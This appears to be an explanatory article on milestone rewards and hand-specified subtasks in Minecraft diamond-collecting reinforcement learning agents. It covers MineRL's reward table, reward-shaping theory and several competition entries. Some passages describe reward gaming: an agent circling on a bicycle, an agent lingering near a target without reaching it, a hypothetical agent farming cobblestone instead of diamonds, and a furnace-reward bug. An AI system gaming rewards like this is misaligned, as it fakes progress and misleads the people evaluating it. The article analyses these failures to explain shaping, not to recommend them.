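# Milestone rewards and hand-specified subtasks in Minecraft diamond-collecting agents

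## What does an agent have to do to get a diamond in Minecraft?

Minecraft is a video game in which a player explores a world of cube-shaped blocks, breaks them to collect materials, and turns the materials into tools and other items. The game has no set goal, but AI researchers have often tested whether a computer player can get a diamond after starting in a newly generated world with nothing in its inventory. Since 2019 this has been a standard test of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error.

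To get a diamond from diamond ore, an agent needs an iron pickaxe. Making that pickaxe requires smelted iron, mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, and the chain continues back to wood from a tree. These dependencies among items make up the game's *tech tree*. Most of the programs credited with getting a diamond had help with the tech tree from their designers. Often the help was a *milestone reward*, a reward for obtaining an item on the way to the diamond. Some designers instead split the task into separately trained stages or wrote a list of prompts. All of these methods required an *item list*, the designers' own list of the intermediate items that matter.

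### The twelve items

The usual item list has twelve entries.

| Item | Materials used up | Tool or workstation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log | none (hit a tree trunk until it breaks) | none |
| Planks | 1 log makes 4 | none |
| Stick | 2 planks make 4 | none |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | none |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Cobblestone | none (mine stone) | wooden pickaxe |
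| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | crafting table |
| Iron ore | none (mine it) | stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | 1 iron ore, fuel | furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Diamond | none (mine it) | iron pickaxe |

Some of these steps are done in a menu. A player can make planks, sticks and a crafting table anywhere, using a small grid in the inventory, but pickaxes and furnaces need the larger grid of a crafting table placed in the world. Other steps require travel and search. Stone usually lies under soil, iron ore lies in the stone, and diamond ore lies near the bottom of the world, among lava and monsters. Each pickaxe takes two sticks and three units of material, according to Fandom's wiki for players. A pickaxe that is too weak for an ore breaks the block but yields nothing. Iron is the lowest grade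 of pickaxe that can mine diamond, according to Minecraft Search's *Iron Pickaxe*.

For several of the twelve items, an agent needs more than one. According to the recipes on Minecraft Recipe, a crafting table takes four planks and a batch of sticks takes two. The three pickaxes need six sticks, which means two batches, or four planks. The wooden pickaxe takes another three planks, bringing the total to eleven, or three logs. An agent that collects only one log can't make any tools. This total doesn't include fuel for the furnace, though an old wooden pickaxe can be burned to smelt one ingot. The stone pickaxe and the furnace together take eleven cobblestones, and the iron pickaxe takes three pieces of ore.

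*SEIHAI* (2021), a paper on an entry to a Minecraft competition, points out that the standard version of the task rewards an item only the first time the agent obtains it, so the second and third logs earn nothing even though the agent needs them to continue. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes an agent whose designers instead rewarded every copy of an item until the agent had as many as it needed. Their reward therefore includes information about the quantities the recipes require, as well as the names of the items.

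The dependencies in the table permit six of the 479,001,600 possible orderings of the twelve items. Sticks and the crafting table can swap places, and the furnace can come before the stone pickaxe, just after it, or after the iron ore. The order of the other items is fixed.

The order is only nearly forced, because players can sometimes skip steps. According to Fandom, chests in abandoned mineshafts, strongholds and some villages can contain a finished iron pickaxe (currently 7% of the mineshaft chests), and a player who finds one can skip most of the list. In some versions of the game, leaves sometimes drop a stick when broken, so no log is needed to get one. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) found in *MineRL*, a large collection of recorded human play, that people take longer paths to later items when an earlier one is unavailable. Still, a designer who lists the twelve items in the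 table's order has nearly solved the problem of *what to get next*. The list doesn't help an agent find a tree, aim at it, dig without falling into lava or recognise ore in the dark.

### How long it takes a person

The most careful human timings come from *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI project that hired people to play through the *native interface*. The players saw only the screen, used a keyboard and mouse, and dragged items around in menus. The game runs at 20 steps per second, and each step counts as one action. Proficient players took a median of 50 seconds (970 actions) to make a crafting table, 1.2 minutes (1,390 actions) to make wooden tools and 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions) to make stone tools. By then they had obtained seven of the twelve items, and they spent nearly all the remaining time on iron and diamond.

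People usually quote 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, for the whole task, but this figure needs a small correction. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) states that an experienced player takes about 20 minutes to obtain diamonds, citing the VPT work by Baker and colleagues. But Baker and colleagues gave "upwards of 20 minutes" for a diamond *pickaxe*, which takes three diamonds and a return to a crafting table. The first diamond must come earlier, though perhaps not by much. When they asked people to make a diamond pickaxe, 57% of episodes produced an iron pickaxe, 15% a diamond and 12% a diamond pickaxe. Four in five of the players who found a diamond therefore went on to make the pickaxe, which suggests that finding the first diamond is the slow part. Twenty minutes is still a fair order of magnitude for the diamond, though practised humans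 often fail under a time limit too.

The task is harder than its length suggests. Each attempt takes place in a new random world, so an agent cannot memorise where the trees and ore are. Diamonds are scarce. Iron is 20 times as common, according to *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the first contest built around the task. Pickaxes wear out, and a wooden one lasts about 60 uses. A player can also lose progress instantly by dropping a tool, using up a material on the wrong recipe, or dying.

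### Some terms from reinforcement learning

The *agent* is the program that plays the game. At every time step it receives an observation, typically a small image of the screen and often a count of what it is carrying. It then chooses an action, such as walking forward or swinging the tool in its hand. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In this work, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which starts with an empty inventory and ends when the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of time.

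A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action; on most steps it is zero. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. *Reinforcement learning* means adjusting the policy to increase its expected return.

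The discount factor matters a great deal over thousands of steps. Hafner and colleagues used γ = 0.997 for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment and practises inside that model. At that setting, a reward 1,000 steps away, which is 50 seconds of play, counts for about 5% of its full value. A diamond ten minutes away counts for about two parts in 10¹⁶. Such an agent, standing in front of the first tree, has practically nothing to gain from the diamond unless it is also rewarded for something nearer.

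*Exploration* means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. An agent needs it because it can learn only from rewards it has come across. *Behavioural cloning* avoids this problem by training a policy to predict the actions that humans took in recorded play, which requires no rewards.

### Why random action almost never gets far

In Minecraft's native interface, a player who is already facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and Baker and colleagues put the chance that a random policy does this at one half to the power of 60, or roughly one in 10¹⁸. When they trained an agent from random initial weights, with rewards for each item leading to a diamond pickaxe, it almost never reached the first reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

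With easier controls and a better start, random play does get some wood, the simplest item on the list. Guss and colleagues, in the dataset paper, tested a task called Treechop, in which the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns one point per log, up to 64. They cut the controls down to ten actions. A random policy scored 3.81. Two standard reinforcement learning methods scored 3.73 and 2.61 after 1,500 episodes of training, so they had learned nothing useful. Behavioural cloning from human recordings reached 43.9, and people scored the full 64.

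After collecting a log, the agent must complete a series of steps correctly and in order. In the environment built for DreamerV3, the agent chooses among 25 actions, according to PyPI's *Minecraft Diamond Env*. These include turning, walking, attacking, placing a crafting table, and a single command for each recipe (*abstract crafting*, which skips the menus). The first log makes four planks. Making sticks leaves too few planks for a crafting table, and making the table leaves none for sticks, so the agent must cut more wood either way. It must then place the table, stay near it, and issue the pickaxe command while it still holds three planks and two sticks. Until the agent has received a reward for these steps, it has no signal that they are better than wandering.

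If a random agent with a log had a one-in-ten chance of getting from each item to the next within an episode, its chance of completing the eleven steps to a diamond would be one in a hundred billion. That assumption is generous, since the last step requires searching deep underground for a rare block and surely has much worse odds than one in ten. This rough estimate is consistent with the competition proposal by Guss and colleagues, which called it "practically impossible" for an agent to get a diamond this way.

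*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga et al., 2021) describes the same obstacle. An agent may get no useful feedback on a hard task until it has mastered the tasks beneath it, because every attempt fails in the same way. With milestone rewards, and under the one-in-ten assumption, an agent that is rewarded for planks will soon make planks by chance and learn to make them again. It then has a one-in-ten chance of making the table, and so on up the list. Eleven searches with odds of one in ten replace a single search with odds of one in a hundred billion. This works only if the agent can get each item by chance once it has the one before, which was not the case for the OpenAI agent and its 60 consecutive button presses.

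### MineRL and ObtainDiamond

Much of the later work builds on MineRL, a project started at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. Guss and colleagues set up a public game server, recorded volunteers playing, and released more than 500 hours of recordings, which contain over 60 million pairs of a game state and the action a human took in it. They also released a set of tasks that run on Malmo, Microsoft's research simulator for Minecraft. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience, and AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, had used the equivalent of 200 years of play. Guss and colleagues hoped that human demonstrations would let researchers with smaller budgets, or with real robots, train agents on far less.

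One of the tasks was *ObtainDiamond*, in which the agent starts at a random place in a random world with an empty inventory and has to get a diamond. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft and elsewhere organised a competition around it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019. An episode lasted at most 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes, and ended early if the agent died. No team got a diamond that year, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020).

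In the 2019 dataset paper, the agent gets one point for the diamond and nothing for the steps before it. In the competition proposal, Guss and colleagues added rewards for the eleven items on the way, citing the difficulty of the task. Later projects adopted this twelve-item version. MineRL's documentation has the same list for a later task, with a diamond shovel added at the end, and DreamerV3's designers gave one point for each of the twelve items.

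Hafner and colleagues describe their agent as the first to collect diamonds "from scratch", without human data, and from "sparse rewards". Apart from gaining or losing 0.01 points with each heart of health, the agent can earn a reward at most twelve times in an episode of up to 36,000 steps, which is sparse in the everyday sense. But someone had already picked the twelve items that lead to a diamond from the 391 kinds in the agent's inventory. Other designers supplied similar knowledge through separately trained stages or written prompts, and many also added human recordings or simplified the controls. What information about the order of the items had designers already given the agents said to learn "from sparse rewards" or "from scratch"?

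## In what sense are milestone rewards sparse, and do they change the task?

In ObtainDiamond, a log is worth one point and a diamond 1,024. Guss and colleagues set these values in their proposal for the 2019 competition. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers kept them for the next contest.

| Item | Reward | Total so far |
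|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

Milani and colleagues describe the reward as doubling with each item and quadrupling for the diamond. This is right except that the stick and crafting table have the same reward, as do the furnace and stone pickaxe. The recipes allow either order within each pair. An item is always worth more than the other items on the list that it requires, so the values follow the tech tree closely.

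DreamerV3's reward of one point per item gives partial progress a much larger share of the total than MineRL's reward does. An agent that stops after making stone tools and a furnace has 99 of MineRL's 1,571 points, or 6%, but 8 of DreamerV3's 12, or 67%.

### Why each item earns a reward only once

An agent earns nothing for a second copy of an item, so it can't keep raising its score by collecting the same easy items repeatedly. An agent that never finds a diamond can earn at most 547 points, about half the diamond's value.

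MineRL's *General Information* page also describes a "dense" version of the task, ObtainDiamondDense, which uses the same reward values but gives the reward every time the agent obtains a listed item. In that version, 64 pieces of cobblestone give as much reward as a diamond, and mining them takes little more than one wooden pickaxe. Getting a diamond also ends the episode, so an agent that had learned to mine cobblestone would have a reason to avoid diamonds and keep collecting reward.

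MineRL 0.2.4 accidentally contained the loophole. In a thread on the competition's forum, *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*, a user reported that the environment gave a reward whenever the number of logs or furnaces in the inventory rose from zero to one. The user could put a furnace down, break it, pick it up and collect another 32 points. Doing this 32 times would earn as many points as a diamond. The developers fixed the bug in version 0.2.5.

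Entrants noticed another mistake. A log earns one point and everything else in the table earns an even number, so any episode that starts with a log should end with an odd total. In the thread *How is the "reward" on leaderboard page computed?*, entrants complained that their totals were even, because the evaluation was doubling the rewards. Someone working on the competition confirmed the error and explained that the official task was the version whose rewards were "sparse and one time only".

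### Three meanings of "sparse"

That reply used "sparse" for a reward that an agent can earn twelve times. The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and a reward can be sparse in one sense but not in the others.

A reward can be *rare in time*, meaning that it is zero on almost every step. ObtainDiamond's rewards are rare in this sense, because even an agent that earns twelve in an episode of 18,000 steps averages only one per 1,500 steps, and most agents earn far fewer.

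A reward is *goal-only* if the agent gets nothing until it finishes the task. In MineRL's Navigate task, for example, the agent must walk to a target about 64 metres away, and it earns 100 points only when it arrives. A diamond-only reward is also goal-only, but the reward in the table above is not.

A reward can also be *free of hints*, meaning that the designer has put nothing into it about how to do the task. This has little to do with how often the agent receives a reward. Treechop, the MineRL task of collecting 64 logs, gives up to 64 rewards in an episode, and none of them is a hint, because collecting logs is the task itself. ObtainDiamond gives at most twelve rewards, and eleven of them are hints, because they reward steps on the way to the diamond.

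In the MineRL papers, "sparse" mostly means that rewards are rare in time. In the 2019 proposal, Guss and colleagues describe the task as sparse "in both its time structure and long time horizon". *JueWu-MC* (2021), a paper on a later competition entry, calls the reward "highly sparse" because only the first copy of each item on the way to the diamond counts. MineRL's documentation uses the word for both ObtainDiamond and Navigate, so the word alone doesn't show whether a reward is given only for reaching the goal.

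None of this usage is wrong, but it doesn't show that an agent worked out for itself what to collect. The organisers plainly regarded rewards for particular items as outside knowledge when entrants supplied them. Guss, Milani and colleagues explain that the 2020 rules allowed rewards for curiosity but not "bonus rewards for encountering specific objects", although the official reward already included eleven such bonuses.

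### How much searching the milestones save

The one-in-ten odds in the earlier estimate were generous. If the agent instead has a 1% chance per episode of finding each of twelve steps once it has mastered the previous ones, it needs about 100 episodes per step with milestone rewards, or 1,200 to reach a diamond. A diamond-only reward would take about 10²⁴ episodes, since the chance of finding all twelve steps in one episode is 0.01¹².

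At 15 minutes per episode, 1,200 episodes take 300 hours of play, while 10²⁴ episodes take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years, or two billion times the age of the universe. In general, if there are *n* steps and the agent has a chance *p* of finding each one, it needs *n*/*p* episodes with milestone rewards and 1/*pⁿ* with a diamond-only reward.

Neither formula includes the number of points, so in this model one point per item works as well as MineRL's doubling. The number of episodes needed depends heavily on which items earn a reward. If the designer forgets one item, the agent has to find two steps in a single episode, which takes about 10,000 episodes instead of 200, and the total rises from 1,200 to 11,000. If the designer rewards only every second item, the total is 60,000, which is still far lower than with no list at all.

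The model makes several assumptions that favour milestones:

- One success is enough for the agent to master a step. Real agents need many. If it took 1,000 successes, the milestone figure would be 1.2 million episodes.
- The agent never fails at a step it has mastered. If it repeated each one only 90% of the time, it would need about 2,300 episodes. At 50% it would need about 410,000, because it would seldom get far enough to practise the late steps.
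- Every step is equally easy to find. In practice the first log through the native interface and the diamond itself are far harder than making planks.

It also assumes that an agent rewarded only for the diamond has no other guidance, such as human recordings or a reward for seeing new things. With either, 10²⁴ would be much too high.

The competition limited entrants to eight million frames of play, or about 444 full-length episodes, well short of the 1,200 episodes in the model's favourable estimate. The organisers expected entrants to compensate with human recordings.

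### Shaping rewards that don't change the best policy

Adding rewards to speed up learning (*reward shaping*) can change what an agent ends up doing. In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point (recounted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

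The slides explain a paper of the same name, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out how to add rewards safely. The designer gives every state *s* of the environment a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs the same amount, apart from discounting. A bicycle that returns to where it started has gained nothing by going round.

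Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer picks. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over an episode of *N* steps from state s₀ to state s_N, every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect how policies rank. In a task that never ends, the middle term shrinks to zero as *N* grows, provided the potential is bounded. The ranking of all policies, including mediocre ones, then stays the same.

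*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also states the theorem's converse, that among extra rewards that depend on the agent's transitions, only this form is safe in every environment. A different form may still be harmless in a particular environment, but someone has to show that it is.

Minecraft episodes end, and the potential of the final state can then change which behavior is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so it chooses the second whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, as practically any discount factor in use is. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero in whatever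 state an episode stops, even if it stops only because time ran out. The agent then loses on the last step whatever potential it has built up.

Human scores on MineRL's Navigate task fit the formula. The dense version of the task adds a reward at each step for the distance the agent has closed, which is equivalent to using the negative of the distance to the target as the potential, with γ = 1. Any route to the target should therefore earn 64 points on top of the 100 for reaching it, however winding the route is. Human players scored 100 on the goal-only version and 164 on the dense one, according to the 2019 proposal.

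DQN, a standard learning method, scored 0 on the goal-only version and 55.59 on the dense one. The higher score doesn't show that the agent reached the target, because an agent can earn nearly 64 points on the dense version by walking up to the target and never touching it. It keeps its reward for getting close when time runs out. After pretraining on human recordings, the same method scored 6 on the goal-only version and 94.96 on the dense one. It must have reached the target in at least roughly three out of ten episodes on the dense version, compared with about six in a hundred on the goal-only version, so the extra reward did help that agent with the real task.

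### What MineRL leaves out

Milestone rewards are close to potential-based shaping. Let the potential be the total value of the milestones the agent has reached so far in the episode, excluding the diamond. With γ = 1, the shaping formula gives 1 for the first log, 2 for the first planks and so on, and nothing for a second log, exactly as MineRL does.

This potential depends on everything the agent has obtained, including items it has since used up, such as planks it made into a table. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials like this, which depend on the history of an episode. Ng, Harada and Russell used a similar potential on a small grid where an agent had to pick up numbered flags in order. They included the flags collected so far in the state and based the potential on how many were left.

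The difference comes at the end of the episode. To keep the guarantee, an agent that finishes with an iron pickaxe and no diamond would have to give back all 547 points. MineRL lists no such charge, so the agent keeps them. (With γ below 1, the formula also charges the agent a small fraction of its potential, 1 − γ, on every step. MineRL leaves that out too.)

Designers have a reason not to subtract the milestone rewards at the end of an episode. If they did, every episode without a diamond would have the same total return, whether the agent had made an iron pickaxe or stood still. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes this point about goal-only tasks in general. Its method keeps non-zero potentials at the end to learn faster, giving up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. An agent could still learn from rewards that are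 later subtracted, since it would receive them long before losing them. But a designer who looked only at total returns would see no progress until the first diamond.

### Two policies that the rewards rank differently

Suppose policy A always gets an iron pickaxe but never a diamond. Policy B takes more risks. It gets a diamond in 10% of episodes, stops at the iron pickaxe in 40%, and gets nothing in the remaining 50%. Their average undiscounted returns are as follows.

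| Reward | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond-only (1,024 points) | 0 | 102.4 | B |
| MineRL's values | 547 | 375.9 | A |
| One point per item | 11 | 5.6 | A |
| MineRL's values, milestones repaid at the end | 0 | 102.4 | B |

If the task is to get a diamond, B is better, because A never gets one. But A scores higher under both milestone schedules. Later deducting the milestone rewards the agent received restores the original ranking, consistent with the theorem.

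Giving one point per item distorts the task more than MineRL's values do. The diamond accounts for 65% of the maximum return under MineRL's values, but only 8% with one point per item. Suppose B still got nothing in half its episodes but found more diamonds in the other half. Under MineRL's values, its average return would exceed A's once it got a diamond in 27% of all episodes. With one point per item, it would average at most 6 points against A's 11, even if every episode in the good half ended with a diamond.

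MineRL's large final reward therefore gives some protection against an agent that settles for iron. It isn't enough in this example, where the diamond would have to be worth more than 2,735 points for B to score higher.

### When it is safe to reward prerequisites

The usual defence of milestone rewards is that an agent has to pass through the milestones anyway. Guss and colleagues describe them as prerequisites for the full task, which is true of the ordinary route through the tech tree. An agent that gets a diamond by that route in every episode collects all twelve rewards, the most that either schedule offers. If a policy can do this, it is optimal under both the milestone rewards and the diamond-only reward, at least without discounting.

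An agent also can't lose a milestone reward it has already earned, an advantage that the two-policy example hides. Once it has all eleven earlier items, the diamond is the only reward left in the episode, and dying in the search loses it no points. It would therefore be odd for training to stop at policy A. A policy that played like A until it had the iron pickaxe and then dug for diamonds would score higher than A on every row of the table as soon as it found one. The example shows that milestone rewards can rank two policies wrongly, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on them will stop trying after the iron pickaxe.

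The remaining conflict is over the choices an agent makes before it has the iron pickaxe, and time is one source of it. A slow, careful agent might make the pickaxe in nearly every episode but have only a minute left to look for diamonds. A hasty agent might die more often on the way but have ten minutes left when it survives. Milestone rewards favour caution here more than a diamond-only reward does, and a reward of one point per item favours it most.

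The defence also fails if a prerequisite turns out to be unnecessary. An agent that finds an iron pickaxe in a chest could go straight to the diamonds. But in ObtainDiamond, getting a diamond ends the episode, and the ten items the agent skipped are worth 291 points in total, so with enough time it would score more by collecting wood and stone first. With one point per item, the skipped items would be worth ten times as much as the diamond. Such finds are rare enough that this probably matters little in practice.

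For entrants, the official objective was to maximise milestone reward. In 2020 the organisers ranked agents by total milestone reward, averaged over 200 episodes, and did not rank them separately by how often they got a diamond. Policy A would therefore have beaten policy B by 547 points to 376.

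## How did the MineRL competition entries use the order of the items?

MineRL's entrants did not have to discover which items lead to a diamond, because the official reward listed them and the human recordings showed players collecting them in order. Most of the leading teams also used this order to divide the task into stages, and trained a *subtask policy* for each stage, such as one for collecting logs and another for mining stone. In these *hierarchical agents*, a rule or a network chose which policy acted.

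The organisers wanted agents to learn how to play, and they tried to stop entrants from hard-coding their own knowledge of Minecraft. They ran the competition three times and changed the rules on this each time.

### The rules on domain knowledge

The 2019 competition had two rounds. Teams submitted trained agents to the first, and the 13 best teams that had kept to the rules advanced to the second, in which they submitted only the code for training an agent. Milani and colleagues report that the organisers ran this code starting from random weights. Each agent had six days of computing time and eight million frames of play, or about 110 hours. The organisers also changed the game's textures, altered the actions, and deleted any file larger than 4 megabytes so that nobody could submit a pretrained network.

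A computer can enforce limits like these by counting, but the ban on domain knowledge was harder to enforce. An early version of the competition proposal, *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019), ruled out any hand-written policy as part of an agent. Milani and colleagues give the example of a program that switches between subtask policies according to the number of logs collected. This broke the rules, but a network that had learned to switch at the same moment would have complied. The two agents could behave identically in the game, so the organisers had to read the code to tell them apart. The review took a committee more hours than expected, and entrants asked many questions about what the rule meant.

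Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* that the 2019 rules also let entrants specify actions by hand, as long as the choice did not depend on the state of the game. The organisers banned this for 2020. An entrant could no longer add an action such as "walk forward for two seconds", or one that broke a log and then placed a crafting table. Entrants also could not use a hand-written test, such as whether the agent had a certain item, to choose between policies, but they could still use a learned controller.

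The organisers backed up the new rules by encoding the actions and the inventory, leaving only the screen image as it was. They trained one network to turn each action into a list of 64 numbers and another to turn the numbers back into an action, and did the same for the inventory. An entrant's agent dealt only with the encoded versions, so nobody could look up which numbers meant "craft planks" or write code that checked for three logs. The organisers changed the encoding for the second round in case anyone had worked it out.

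They also left the rewards as they were, both in the game and in the recordings, so the order of the items was still visible even though their names were hidden. A team could cut a recorded game into stages wherever a reward appeared, without decoding the inventory. According to Guss and colleagues' retrospective on the 2020 competition, at least three of the seven teams that scored in the final round divided the task by reward, one of them into ten stages.

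In 2021 the organisers split the competition into a "research" track, which kept the disguise, the retraining and the limit of eight million frames, and an "intro" track for newcomers, which dropped all three (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*). Entrants in the intro track could use readable observations, any hardware, and as much training and hand-written code as they liked, but they could not modify the game. One of the organisers' starter programs just played a fixed sequence of actions.

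### CDS and ForgER: a list taken from a recorded game

The team CDS won the 2019 competition with an average of 61.61 points. It presented its entry in *Hierarchical Deep Q-Network from Imperfect Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2019). *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2020) developed the approach into ForgER and explained where its subtasks come from.

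ForgER can take its whole item list from a single recorded game. A program records when each item appears in the player's inventory and merges repeats into one entry with a quantity. The paper's example begins with 6 logs, 24 planks, 1 crafting table, 4 sticks and 1 wooden pickaxe, and ends with an iron pickaxe. The recipes need only three logs for the table and all three pickaxes, so the quantities reflect one player's habits as well as the game's requirements.

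Each item in the list becomes a subtask with its own network, which estimates the expected return of each available action. The agent earns a separate reward for progress on the current subtask, such as one point per log. Once it has the listed quantity, it moves on to the next subtask. The designers also assigned the relevant crafting actions to each subtask.

Training starts with the human recordings and then continues in the game. The networks learn mostly from human play at first, but the share of human examples gradually falls to zero, which is the "forgetting" in ForgER's name. Skrynnik and colleagues phased out the recordings because the players made mistakes and because their free camera movements did not translate well into the agent's smaller set of actions. On Treechop, where the maximum is 64 logs, ForgER scored 62, against 49 for a similar method that kept using the human data.

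ForgER's switching rule looks a lot like the one that the 2019 organisers gave as an example of cheating, since the agent stops collecting logs when it has enough. However, ForgER takes the required number of logs from a recording rather than from a programmer. The organisers accepted the winning entry after their review, but Guss, Castro and colleagues later noted that the top 2019 solutions would not comply with the 2020 rules.

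Skrynnik and colleagues also tested ForgER++, a version in which they adjusted the automatically extracted list by hand. They compared both versions with a reproduction of the 2019 winner, training all three without the competition's limits. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 1,000, in which each agent obtained an item.

| Item | 2019 winner, reproduced | ForgER | ForgER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
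| Log | 859 | 882 | 867 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 713 | 744 | 789 |
| Cobblestone | 687 | 730 | 779 |
| Stone pickaxe | 642 | 698 | 751 |
| Iron ore | 96 | 109 | 231 |
| Furnace | 19 | 48 | 98 |
| Iron ingot | 19 | 48 | 98 |
| Iron pickaxe | 12 | 43 | 83 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward | 57.7 | 74.1 | 104.3 |

The comparison between ForgER and ForgER++ is the closest thing in the MineRL literature to a direct measurement of what the designer's list contributes. According to the paper, the two methods differ only in the list. With the edited list, the average reward was 41% higher and the number of iron pickaxes nearly doubled. The single diamond added one point to the average. Luck in training may account for part of the gap, since the table has only one set of results for each method.

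The furnace row shows that the order of a list can greatly affect the score. A furnace needs only cobblestone, so an agent can make one as soon as it has mined enough. But all three agents made exactly as many furnaces as they smelted ingots, which suggests that their lists put the furnace after the iron ore. That order is valid and makes no difference to getting a diamond, but it lowered the competition score. The reproduced winner made a stone pickaxe in 623 more episodes than it made a furnace. Moving the furnace earlier in its list would have let it make one in those episodes too, without any improvement in learning. At 32 points each, those furnaces would have raised its average score by about 20 points, to 78.

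### SEIHAI: five stages and a learned scheduler

No team got a diamond in 2020 either. The organisers disqualified the team they had first ranked top, with 72.51 points, for breaking the rules. That left SEIHAI, team HelloWorld's entry, in first place with 39.55 points.

SEIHAI's designers divided the task by hand into chopping trees, making a wooden pickaxe, digging stone, making a stone pickaxe and furnace, and searching for everything else. *SEIHAI* justifies this split by arguing that a single policy could hardly learn such different skills without forgetting some of them.

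To switch between stages, the designers considered moving on whenever the agent earned a reward. This would have failed at the first step, because the agent would have stopped chopping after one log. It would also have been a hand-written rule. They trained a network, the scheduler, to do the job instead:

1. They cut each recorded game into five parts. The first cut came when the player had enough logs to get as far as a stone pickaxe, and a later one when the player had enough stone for that pickaxe and a furnace.
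2. They labelled every moment of play with the part it belonged to.
3. They trained the scheduler to predict the label from the current state. During play, its prediction decided which policy acted.

The disguised inventory made it hard to count logs, so the team counted rewards instead, using recordings from the version of the task that rewards every log and every stone. The team also took the two thresholds from these recordings, and *SEIHAI* notes that the organisers allowed this. The rules prohibited programming the agent to switch at a set number of logs, but they allowed training a network on labels that changed at that number.

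The five policies involved very different amounts of learning. The tree-chopping policy used reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for staying close to human play, first on Treechop and then on the full task. The wooden-pickaxe policy was a small network that copied human crafting actions and took only the inventory as input, not the game image. The stone-digging policy imitated the recordings. The policy for the stone pickaxe and furnace involved no learning in the game and picked at random from a small set of actions that had changed the inventory at that point in human games. The last policy mixed stone-digging with random actions and, after obtaining the iron ore, acted entirely at random.

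In the final evaluation of 200 episodes, SEIHAI got a log in 64%, a wooden pickaxe in 46%, cobblestone in 36%, a stone pickaxe in 31.5% and iron ore in 7%. It never smelted an ingot. In 47 episodes it finished with a stone pickaxe and a furnace but no iron ore, and those episodes accounted for 23 of its 39.55 points.

In SEIHAI's fourth stage, the agent already had the materials and chose at random from a handful of crafting actions, so it soon found the right ones. Random choice almost never gets far in the full game, but it was good enough for this step, one of the most valuable in the run, mainly because SEIHAI divided the game into stages.

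### JueWu-MC: stages cut by delay

Tencent's team, X3, won the 2021 research track with 76.97 points. The team used a general rule to derive the stages of its agent, JueWu-MC, from the official rewards. It treated anything that earns a reward as a separate skill and looked at how long human players took to earn each reward. It then made each skill with a long delay its own stage and merged neighbouring skills with short delays into one stage. This produced seven stages, with boundaries in much the same places as SEIHAI's.

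A network that read only the disguised inventory chose the stage. The team trained it on the recordings, the same way SEIHAI's designers had trained their scheduler. For each stage, *JueWu-MC* compares the two agents by the percentage of attempts that succeeded once the agent had completed the previous stage.

| Stage | SEIHAI | JueWu-MC | JueWu-MC's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wood | 64% | 92% | reinforcement learning from human play |
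| 2. Wooden pickaxe | 78.6% | 96% | vote among ten imitation policies |
| 3. Stone | 78.3% | 96% | imitation |
| 4. Stone pickaxe and furnace | 84.7% | 87% | random choice among three kinds of action |
| 5. Iron ore | 23% | 46% | reinforcement learning |
| 6. Iron pickaxe | 0% | 11% | random choice among three kinds of action |
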